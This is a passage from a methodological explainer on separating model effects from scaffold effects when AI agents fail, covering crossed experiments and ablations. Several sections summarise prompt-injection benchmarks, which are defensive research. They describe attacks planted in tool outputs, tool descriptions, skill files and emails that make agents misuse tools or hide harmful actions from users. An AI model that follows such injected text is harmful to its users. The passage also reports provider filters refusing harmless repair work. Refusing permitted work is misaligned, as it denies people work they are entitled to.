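Changing the model also brings in features that its provider adds. In *Incident-Arena*, more than a third of the failures of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were runs that the agent never declared finished, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its provider giving it too few resources. Some providers' safety filters refused harmless repair work because it resembled hacking. Fu and colleagues retried those runs up to three times and then counted them as failures. Reasoning settings also differ between providers. HAL's software translated "high" effort into 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish what its own levels mean. In 21 of HAL's 36 comparisons, higher effort left accuracy the same or lowered it.

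Finally, the scaffold may use the model for more than one job. *CAITLYN* (2026) compares models inside opencode, a coding agent, with a defence against prompt injection switched on. The same model runs both the agent and the defence, so swapping the model changes both. Attacks succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases with every model, which is good evidence that the defence works with a range of models. The result doesn't show how well any of the models would resist an attack without the defence.

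### Frozen-context tests

Comparing models on a single step avoids several of these problems. The investigator takes the exact context that the scaffold sent to the model at that step, sends it many times to each of several models, and compares their next outputs. This works because a model keeps nothing between calls and sees only what the scaffold sends. If model A forwards the invoice in 45 of 50 attempts and model B in 2 of 50, the models respond differently to that context. If every model forwards it, the context is worth examining more closely.

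Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues built a security benchmark, b³, on this principle in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025). They call the model inside an agent its "backbone" and each frozen context a "threat snapshot". A snapshot consists of the agent's state, the place where an attacker can insert text, and a rule that scores from 0 to 1 how far the model's output achieves the attacker's aim.

They wrote snapshots for ten imaginary agents at three levels of defence. The first level has minimal security instructions. The second has a stricter system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third adds a step in which the same model checks the output, so swapping the model at this level replaces both the agent's model and the checker, as in *CAITLYN*.

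To collect attacks, the researchers had 947 people play a hacking game against seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the 210 that worked best on average, 21 for each agent. Every model then faced each attack five times at each level, which makes 3,150 scored outputs per model. Its vulnerability score is the average:

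$$V(m) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\;\frac{1}{21}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_j}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(m, a, j)$$

Here $j$ runs over the 30 snapshots, $\mathcal{A}_j$ is the set of attacks for that snapshot's agent, and $s_k$ is the score of model $m$ on the $k$-th repetition.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on were among the most secure of the 34 models. Reasoning made most models safer, except for some of the smallest, and larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones. The best and worst models stayed much the same across the three levels of defence, but the ranking changed with the type of task under attack, for instance whether the attacker wanted the model to call a tool or to change the text of its answer.

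Bazinska and colleagues held the snapshots and attacks fixed when they calculated the published confidence intervals, so the intervals cover only the variation between repeated outputs. They checked separately that other ways of choosing attacks gave a similar ranking. But players wrote the attacks against seven models, so the other 27 faced only attacks designed for different models. The researchers also point out that the comparison between open and closed models is uneven, because closed models usually come with their provider's extra filters, while the open ones ran without any.

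A frozen context also leaves out much of what determines whether harm occurs. Model B might never have opened the stranger's email, and so never have reached the recorded step. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot with a poisoned document can't show how likely the agent is to retrieve that document. The test also ends at the model's output, before the scaffold might block the call or the model might correct its mistake.

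The recorded history can also cause problems because it contains the first model's earlier messages, which the second model would not have written, and may lack the first model's hidden reasoning. If Codex has already shortened the conversation, part of the history is in an encrypted record that another provider's model probably cannot read. Bazinska and colleagues suggest treating a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. This helps only if the new model would reach the context in each snapshot.

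### Comparing models on prompt injection

Dziemian and colleagues' competition used a slightly longer version of the frozen context. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation, and the attacker could insert text at one marked place near the end. The model then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. For an attack to succeed, the model usually had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message. Across about 272,000 attempts, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

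These rates don't quite isolate the effect of changing the model, because the attackers chose which models to attack and how hard to try. The settings also differed slightly. The organisers turned reasoning off to be fair to models that lack it, but it stayed on for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios with graphical interfaces, where Gemini did worst.

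In a better-controlled follow-up experiment, the researchers ran the same 2,679 attacks against every model. Each attack had already worked at least once, and none needed images. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the least robust. Its rate was 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Because only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were fitted to its weaknesses, Opus 4.5 had an easier test than the weaker models. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had first beaten, so a single rerun on a new model would have proved little.

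A model's safety rank can depend on where in the context the attacker's text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put 13 models into the standard scaffold of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. They placed the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, and kept everything else the same. For 35 of the 78 pairs of models (45%), the model that was safer in the first case was less safe in the second. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

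Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker's text 8.8% of the time when the text was in a tool's output and 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% and 6.8% of the time, respectively. A company that replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Flash would therefore remove most of its failures if attackers could only influence tool outputs, but would have far more if they could write tool descriptions. The scaffold and the source of its tools determine which of these an attacker can reach.

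These two models are extreme cases. The median model was only 1.4 points more vulnerable at its worse location than a test of tool outputs alone would show. The number of attacks also varied by model. In the banking tasks, for example, GPT-4.1 faced 45 and Gemini 3 Flash faced 144. Comparing the two locations within each model is therefore more reliable than comparing models with each other.

The attacker's goal also matters. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that pursue a fixed, separate goal with attacks that push the agent towards a wrong result close to its assigned task. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the fixed-goal attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which made the three look equally safe. The attacks close to the task succeeded on the first attempt in 6.2%, 16.0% and 14.7% of cases, respectively. These rates count only cases where the agent reached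 the malicious text, so, like frozen-context tests, they don't measure how often a model would come across it.

The choice of scorer can move the result by a few points. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 21,532 runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when judged by a rule-based check. A comparison also needs to measure how well the agent does its ordinary tasks, because an agent that gets little done is hard to misuse. In *CAITLYN*, attacks succeeded slightly less often with Qwen3.8-Max than with Kimi K3 (0.4% against 1.7%), but Qwen3.8-Max safely completed only 26% of its tasks, compared with 59% for Kimi K3.

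Some differences between models hold up when the route of attack changes. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports attacks on several models in the agent scaffold OpenClaw through three routes: skill files (instructions that extend what the agent can do), emails and web pages. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 90% of cases through skill files, 75% through emails and 60% through web pages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 55%, 45% and 20%. Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate was at least 30 points lower on every route, which is much stronger evidence of a difference between the models than a gap on one route would be. Its rates still depended on the scaffold, because in another one, Nanobot, its overall rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6% and email became more dangerous than skill files.

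## Experiments that change the scaffold or cross both

An engineer can also keep the model and change the scaffold. A scaffold swap is harder to interpret than a model swap because it replaces the prompts, tools, memory rules and stopping rules all at once. If the agent improves, something in the new scaffold helped that particular model. To find out whether the new scaffold would help other models too, researchers use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold. Several groups published crossed experiments in 2026, and they disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

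### Three similar models in three graded scaffolds

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does when the models are similar in ability. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The three models had scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a public coding leaderboard. Each pairing of model and scaffold went through the tasks twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

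Each scaffold does more than the one before it. The minimal scaffold adds every step to the context, passes raw tool errors to the model and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, puts errors into a fixed format and tries failed calls up to three times. The full scaffold also makes the model check itself at each step, detects repeated actions, validates the output and can return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over both passes.

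| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average variance of 18.48 squared points across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Both figures include the interaction between scaffold and model. Separating it out with the earlier variance formula gives 16.7 squared points for the scaffold (88%), 0.6 for the model (3%) and 1.8 for the interaction (9%). The ratio of scaffold variance to model variance is then about 30, but it means little because the model variance is so small that the ratio is unstable, and three equally good models could easily produce a variance of 0.6 squared points by chance.

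The scaffold effect looks reliable, since moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised every model's score in both passes, by 8 to 14 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because all three models used fewer tokens in the full scaffold. The traces suggest that the full scaffold's checks helped, because they caught many failed edits and broken tests before the agent submitted its work. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke tests that had previously passed.

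### Whether the six ranking reversals exceed noise

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report six ranking reversals, where one model beats another in one scaffold and loses to it in a different one. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons, but at most six of them can be reversals. If two models change places between the minimal and improved scaffolds, and again between the improved and full ones, they are back in their original order, so each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. If the models were equally good in every scaffold and their order were random, a grid like this would still show six reversals 47% of the time.

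Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one extra solved task in 200 attempts. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal scaffold, and Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved one. Both pairs were tied in the first pass, leaving only three reversals. Those three recur in the second pass, and all occur because GLM-5.1 gained more than the others when moved from the improved scaffold to the full one. It gained 9 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 5 and Kimi gained 1.5.

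Even these three recurring reversals may be noise, depending on how much scores vary between passes. In each of the nine cells, the two passes agree to within one point. If the agents are really that steady, gaps of 2 points are real for these 100 tasks. But the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found over ten passes implies that two passes over 100 tasks would typically differ by 2 to 5 points. They tested other models, so the comparison is rough, but nine agreements this close would be surprising with that much variation. The reversal most likely to be real is GLM against Kimi, where GLM goes from 2.5 points behind to 5 points ahead. The other two involve gaps of 2 to 2.5 points and could easily be chance. Even close agreement between passes can't show how the models would rank on a different 100 tasks.

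### Strong and weak models in competing products

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks such as parsing financial filings, animating a 3D character and choosing between two readings of an X-ray. They measured how often an agent completed a task in full.

In the OpenClaw scaffold, pass rates ranged from 4.3% with Grok 4.3 to 21.1% with GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. (The paper's text counts 12 models, but its results table lists 14.) With GPT-5.5, pass rates ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds, a spread of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, the spread across three scaffolds was 7.2 points. Sun, Han and colleagues conclude that the choice of model accounts for roughly three times as much spread as the choice of scaffold.

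That comparison makes the model's effect look larger in two ways. First, the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of things compared, and there were many more models than scaffolds. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, at 4.9 points across the models, 1.9 across GPT-5.5's scaffolds and 3.7 across Opus 4.7's. Second, the models differ greatly in ability. The five best in OpenClaw are only 7.0 points apart, about the same as the gap across Opus 4.7's scaffolds.

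The same results table shows a large scaffold effect that the comparison leaves out. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw (the researchers' simplified version of OpenClaw) and 7.2% in Codex, a spread of 13.3 points from the scaffold alone. The 4.9-point spread for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance, because with about 150 tasks, a pass rate near 20% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 points either way if it comes from a single run.

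Sun, Han and colleagues support their conclusion with an analysis of failed runs by Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Language models read the records and classified 31% of the failures as errors of understanding and 47% as errors of approach. The researchers treat both kinds as limits of the model. But the errors of approach include runs that stopped early or left out required files, which made up 17% of the failures. A scaffold's stopping rule or its handling of a long context can cause the same problems. Because the analysis covers only one scaffold, it can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused these failures.

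### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested similar models in deliberately unequal scaffolds, while Sun, Han and colleagues tested weak and strong models in scaffolds that already worked well. Sun, Han and colleagues describe their scaffolds, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, as sharing the same broad architecture, and they gave each one the same 14 tools for controlling a desktop. The two results don't contradict each other, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to models of comparable ability.

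The tasks matter as well, and *When Agents Fail* lets us see how much. Zhang and colleagues ran four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) in four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents). They used four benchmarks, with four repetitions of each task, and also ran three of the models on two more benchmarks. Including some extra reference systems and stress tests, the study covers 52,168 runs.

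For another fully crossed grid, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three coding models that are small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. They put each model in six open-source scaffolds and gave every pairing one attempt at the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Applying the variance formula to the scores from all three studies gives these shares:

| Study and benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
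|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, software repair | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| *When Agents Fail*, software repair (SWE-bench-45) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| *When Agents Fail*, command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| *When Agents Fail*, customer services (VitaBench) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| *When Agents Fail*, long-context planning (LOCA-Bench) | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues, software repair | 10% | 56% | 34% |

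The four middle rows use the same models and scaffolds, yet the model's share ranges from 9% to 86%. On VitaBench, almost every run finished properly in every scaffold, so the model accounted for most of the difference. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over a very long context, Codex CLI scored between 36% and 87%, while the other three scaffolds never exceeded 35%. Codex may have scored higher because it manages long contexts better, but the experiment doesn't isolate that feature. All the interaction shares are somewhat too high because they include chance variation.

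Zhang, Xu and colleagues would consider their claim false if a crossed experiment on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, found more average variance across models than across scaffolds. VitaBench comes close to meeting that condition. Even without Qwen3.6, by far the weakest model there, the average variance is about 15 squared points across models and 9 across scaffolds. It is debatable whether the other three models are comparable, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues admit that they can't test comparability without relying on scaffolds.

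The choice of scaffolds also affects these shares. Two of the six scaffolds in *Pairing Matters*, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, guide the model through set phases, and Zhao and colleagues ran both without their usual test-based checks. Leaving out these two reduces the scaffold's share from 56% to 31% and raises the interaction's share to 51%.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) again found that the scaffold made a large difference. It tested eight models in six scaffolds on 106 tasks in programming, data analysis and office work, with each combination attempting each task once. Averaged over the models, scores ranged from 52.4 in OpenClaw to 76.2 in NanoBot. The score multiplies task completion by a language model's rating of how the agent worked, and falls to zero if the agent broke a security rule, so some of the 23.8-point gap may reflect working style rather than finished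 tasks. OpenClaw came last, but in *Agents' Last Exam* GPT-5.5 did nearly as well in it as in Codex, so a scaffold's rank on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

### Finishing a run and completing the task

A low score can mean that the agent couldn't do the task, or that it crashed, ran out of time or failed to hand over its work. Zhang and colleagues separate these with the valid completion rate. For task $i$ and repetition $r$, let $N_{i,r}$ be 1 if the run ends normally and $V_{i,r}$ be 1 if it leaves a result that the evaluator can score, whether right or wrong. With $R$ repetitions of each task in a set $\mathcal{T}$,

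$$\text{VCR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|\,R}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{r=1}^{R} N_{i,r}\,V_{i,r}$$

On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark about choosing and applying skill files, MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI scored only 36. Just over a third of its runs ended validly, but those averaged about 95. An engineer should therefore look first at why the other runs didn't end validly. Their tasks may also have been harder, so they might not average 95 even if they all did.

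Kimi K2.7 had the reverse problem on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that extends over several simulated days. Zhang and colleagues made 400 attempts in each scaffold:

| Scaffold | Valid completion rate | Mean score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

In Codex CLI and Pi CLI, nearly every run ended cleanly with most of the work undone. Checking only for crashes and timeouts would have made these two look like the most reliable of the four scaffolds. Nearly half of DeepAgents' runs didn't end validly, but it still scored almost five times as high because the benchmark gives partial credit for work done before a run breaks off.

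The crossed design shows that neither Kimi nor Codex CLI alone explains their low score together. Kimi's score fell 58 points when it moved from OpenCode to Codex CLI, while MiniMax M3's fell only 11. Someone who had varied only the model or only the scaffold would probably have blamed whichever one they varied.

To find a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues searched the records for steps at which Kimi's reasoning included an intention to act, but its response contained neither a tool call nor visible text. They found such steps in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in the other two scaffolds. Almost every such step was the model's last response in the run. However, affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected ones in the same scaffold, and more than nine in ten of the Codex attempts had no such step and still did badly. The audit therefore found a fault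 at the boundary between model and scaffold, but the cause of most of the lost points remains unknown.

The interaction residuals across the six benchmarks are also better evidence of interaction than the six reversals in the three-by-three grid. For 10 of the 12 pairings of three models and four scaffolds, the 95% interval around the average residual excludes zero. The largest residuals are +8.7 points for Kimi in Pi CLI and +7.9 for MiniMax in OpenCode. But these figures measure valid completion, so the pairing with the highest residual may not solve the most tasks. Kimi in Pi CLI includes the ClawMark runs that scored 12.

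### Failure types that follow the scaffold or the pairing

If a scaffold produced the same kinds of failure with every model, an investigator could often recognise a scaffold fault from the failures alone. Vats and Golev suggest in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that this is possible. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The main failures were reasoning errors in Goose, failed checks and exhausted turn limits in OpenHands-SDK, and idle loops and timeouts in OpenCode. Both models showed the same pattern, so Vats and Golev attribute it to the scaffolds.

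In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao and colleagues classified 1,100 failed runs and found that 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent were loops without progress or exhausted budgets. In the same scaffold, the share was 35% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% for Devstral-Small. In OpenHands, it was 32% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. If two models happen to share a tendency, a failure pattern can look like a property of the scaffold, and testing a third model may show otherwise.

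The labels are imperfect. Two language models classified the failures independently and agreed on 784 of the 1,100, and one of them then labelled the rest. Zhao and colleagues also changed some time and step limits during the study, and the limits weren't equivalent across scaffolds. This matters most for the category that includes exhausted budgets. Still, labelling alone can't explain a difference as large as the one between 95% and 25% in one scaffold.

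The scaffold had little visible effect on success in Vats and Golev's experiment. Comparing scaffolds task by task for each model, they found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest had a confidence interval that excluded zero. With 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The tokens used per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40, so a company could switch scaffolds, see no change in its failure rate and still pay many times as much for each success.

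Zhao and colleagues found much larger differences in success, with gaps of 28 to 44 points between the best and worst scaffold for each model. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 42 in OpenHands and 51 in SWE-agent. Devstral-Small, which the OpenHands maintainers helped develop, did best in OpenHands. We would expect this if training suits a model to a particular scaffold, but one such model with one attempt per task is too little evidence to establish it.

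### Whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold

A stronger model might cope better with a confusing prompt or an unhelpful error message. If so, scaffold faults would cause fewer failures as models improve, and an investigator could give the scaffold less attention. Yao and colleagues found some support for this in *Harness-Bench*, where models with higher average scores also varied less between scaffolds. This may be partly because scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary.

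micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reached a similar view from results published by the software company Ramp. Ramp had run coding models in their own developers' scaffolds and in a generic one that offers only a command line. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold and Grok 4.7 lost 9.0, while Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Across 13 models, those with higher scores on a general index of intelligence tended to lose less.

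The relationship is weak. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051), and with only 13 models, the data fit anything from almost no correlation to a strong one. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same index score (41 and 42), but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and Terra lost 9.8. Each model also started from a different scaffold, so a large loss could mean either that the model depends heavily on scaffolding or that its developer's scaffold is very good. Two of the three models that lost the most were OpenAI's, and two of the three that lost the least were Anthropic's, which fits either explanation.

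Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold will still matter when models get better, because even a very capable model can't recover information the scaffold has dropped or respond to an error the scaffold never reports. They add that developers have kept redesigning scaffolds as models improved, and that automated changes to a scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%.

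The point about missing information is right, but we can't infer from it how large the scaffold's effect will be. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that a more capable model can make fewer errors, which would leave fewer for a scaffold's recovery features to fix. They couldn't test this with their grid because they chose three models of nearly equal ability. Those models differed most in the full scaffold, so a better scaffold doesn't always even out differences between models.

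Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They reanalysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that, for a given price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. Holding price fixed is useful for buyers, but it removes part of the model's effect because stronger models usually cost more to run. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether strong models need less help from a scaffold. They present their expectation as a personal view, and their data cover too short a period to show a trend.

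Other results conflict on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold. In *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 varied much less across scaffolds than GPT-5.4 did. In *Pairing Matters*, however, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved the most tasks overall and also had the widest range across scaffolds, from 19 to 63. MiniMax M3 had the highest average on LOCA-Bench and ranged from 13% to 87%. A strong model may well lose little in a plain scaffold whose tools it can use, which is roughly what Ramp tested, but it could still do badly in an incompatible one. A model's strength alone is therefore not a reason to rule out the scaffold when an agent fails.

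### The "harness card"

Comparisons like these are possible only if people know which scaffold produced a result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published agent score should come with a "harness card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings:

- Execution covers where the agent runs, what it can access, and its time and step limits.
- Tools covers the list of tools, their descriptions and the format of error messages.
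- Context covers the maximum length, how the scaffold shortens or retrieves history, and any lasting memory.
- Scheduling covers the rules for retrying, stopping and delegating work.
- Observability covers what the scaffold logs and whether anyone can audit a failure afterwards.
- Verification covers checks on the model's output and on the final result.
- Governance covers permissions, the handling of secrets and the points where a person must approve an action.

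In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the card for the full scaffold lists settings that include a context limit of 32,000 tokens, three attempts at failed calls, a return to as many as three earlier states, and complete logs. They ask developers to disclose their scaffolds but don't require everyone to use the same one. For comparing models, they accept either one disclosed scaffold for all the models or a crossed design.

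If an agent fails after an update, an investigator could compare its old and new cards to list the settings that changed, any of which might be the cause. The comparison can't show which change was responsible, and a card can omit a detail that matters, such as the exact wording of a system prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure also doesn't stop a company from trying many scaffolds and publishing only the one that makes its model look best. And an integrator can describe only the parts it can see, so a complete card for an agent built on OpenAI's interface, for example, would also need information from OpenAI.

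## Experiments that remove or alter one scaffold component

Engineers use ablation to find out which part of a scaffold causes or prevents a failure. They remove, disable or replace one component, keep the model and everything else the same, and rerun the same tasks. A component can be as small as one line of the system prompt. Jarmak points out that the result holds only for the configuration tested. For example, the same tool may be useless in one scaffold and essential in another.

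### Prompts

The simplest way to test whether an instruction causes a failure is to delete it, but deletion also shortens the prompt and moves all later text closer to the start, and either change might affect the model. A better test replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length. If the failure disappears with the replacement, the instruction's content mattered. If it disappears only with deletion, length or position is the more likely cause.

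*PsyAgent* (2026) describes a length-matched control for agents that play a character with a set psychological profile. The replacement prompts kept the original format and average length of 514 tokens, but their content didn't match the character. The results suggested that a shorter prompt could not explain the whole loss in the original ablation. They don't prove that the missing profile caused it, because mismatched content can contradict the rest of the prompt. Neutral text should therefore be irrelevant to the task, such as a history of a company's logo.

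Testing an added instruction also requires a control, such as a generic reminder to "work carefully." If the reminder helps as much as a detailed new rule, the rule's details probably did not cause the improvement. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that automatically revise a scaffold in response to its failures. It found that specific changes usually helped more than generic reminders, although combining several changes could alter their benefits.

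An engineer can also move an instruction without changing its words, which tests whether its position matters. Paraphrasing the instruction tests whether the model is responding to its meaning or to particular words. This test needs several paraphrases, because any one might accidentally be clearer or vaguer than the original.

### Tools

Removing a tool shows how well the agent manages without it, which can differ greatly from how much the agent used it. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports the effects of removing components from a group of agents that write test programs for finding software bugs. Without a tool for analysing code structure, the agents recovered most of the same information by reading the code, and their work suffered little. Quality fell most when they lost a report that an earlier stage normally prepared, and they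 spent extra turns rediscovering its contents.

Removing a tool also frees the space its description took up and leaves the model with fewer options. To test whether too many options cause failures, researchers can add tools that the task doesn't need. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, a benchmark of office work, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 5, 10 or 15 tools that looked relevant. Its average completion rate rose by 0.1 to 2.4 points, so having that many extra tools did not cause its failures.

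Rewriting a tool's description or error message changes what the model reads without changing what the tool does. In the expense example, scaffold Y replaced a raw error code with a statement that the claim had not gone through. Y might also differ from scaffold X in other ways, so making only this change in X would directly test the explanation.

The engineer can also intercept a tool call and return a result known to be correct. If the agent then succeeds, the original result was part of the cause. If the agent still fails, a better tool would not have been enough.

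### Memory

Emptying the memory before each run shows whether stored material contributes to a failure. Freezing it, so that the agent can read old notes but not write new ones, shows whether the failure comes from what the agent writes during the run. If the scaffold summarizes earlier conversation, the engineer can supply the full history instead to see whether the summary lost something important. This works only if the history fits into the context, and a very long context can itself cause failures.

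A stored lesson might help an agent only because it includes useful text from an earlier attempt. Jarmak therefore recommends comparing the lesson with the raw record of that attempt as well as with an empty memory.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) alters one part of the conversation history at a time. One set of runs keeps every earlier request but replaces the agent's responses with agreeable, random or empty text. Another keeps the responses and replaces the requests. This can show whether a model's behaviour depends on the earlier requests or on its own responses.

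Developers can also test memory in a product that people are using. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a preregistered plan for doing this with a coding assistant. For 14 days, the scaffold stops inserting stored notes into the context but logs every note it would have inserted. The developers then count how often the assistant starts to rebuild something that a withheld note describes as already existing. Two or more such incidents, with fewer in the preceding 14 days at a similar volume of work, would support the claim that memory prevents them. If no incidents occurred even though at least five relevant notes were withheld, that would count against the claim. The work may change from one fortnight to the next, so switching the notes off in randomly chosen sessions would be a stronger test.

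### Control flow

In many scaffolds the model decides what to do next. An engineer can take that decision away by fixing the order of steps in code, or can put a correct plan into the context and let the model follow it. Malay and colleagues tested the second approach. Their benchmark has 1,150 tasks, such as attaching the right help article to a support case and emailing the customer, and scripts check the final state of the databases. For each task, a person wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out to confirm that it worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed in the three hardest single areas.

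| Plan given to the agent | Customer service | IT service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| Written by Sonnet 4.5 | 27.4 | 22.2 | 30.4 |
| Written by Sonnet 4.5 and divided among sub-agents | 16.2 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Written by a person | 55.7 | 33.3 | 56.5 |

Three weaker models gained 14 to 35 points from the human plans and 5 to 13 points from plans written by Sonnet 4.5. The Sonnet plans serve as a control, and their smaller gains show that having any plan in the context explains only part of the improvement from the human plans.

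Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck, ahead of tool use. The size of the gains supports this, but the human plans also gave the agent some facts that it would otherwise have had to look up or work out. The people who wrote the plans had already reached the correct result, and they cited the relevant company policies and explained which steps depended on others. Even with a human plan, Sonnet 4.5 failed more than 40% of tasks in every area.

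Some failures on this benchmark are unrelated to planning. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that the IT service policy required a field for who had opened an incident, but the server had no such field. An agent that obeyed the policy couldn't create the incident, whatever its plan. Poor planning may also cause a different share of the failures now that newer models complete more tasks. The best model in the original paper completed 37.4%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for Claude Fable 5 in July.

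### Removing a component and adding one

Engineers can remove a component from the full system or add it to a minimal one. Let $f$ be the success rate with the listed components in place. For a system with two components, $A$ and $B$, the two estimates of what $A$ contributes are

$$\text{removal: } f(A,B) - f(B), \qquad \text{addition: } f(A) - f(\varnothing)$$

Removing component $A$ from the full scaffold and adding it to a bare one show the same effect only if $A$ contributes the same amount with and without component $B$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two checks that catch the same mistake. Removing either changes nothing, while adding either to a system with no checks helps a lot. If $A$ is instead a search tool that returns very long results and $B$ shortens tool results, the agent may need both. In that case, removing either greatly hurts performance, while adding either alone helps little.

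*Asclepius* (2026) tests a self-revising operating manual for clinical agents in both a basic system and one that already had a skill library and sub-agents. Adding the manual to the basic system raised the overall score by 0.18, the largest gain from any single component. In the fuller system, it added 0.12, which could be due to chance (p = 0.36). On held-out cases, the gains were only 0.04 and 0.02, and the sub-agents became the most useful single addition.

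Removing a component is usually the better way to explain failures in an existing product, because it shows what the product would have done without that component. Adding a component shows whether it can cause the failure with little help from the rest of the scaffold. Testing every combination answers both questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each component. For four components, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between two components don't distort the estimate for any single one. This kind of design can't fully separate those interactions from one another, so it may show that some pair of components interacts without showing which pair.

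### When a removal changes nothing

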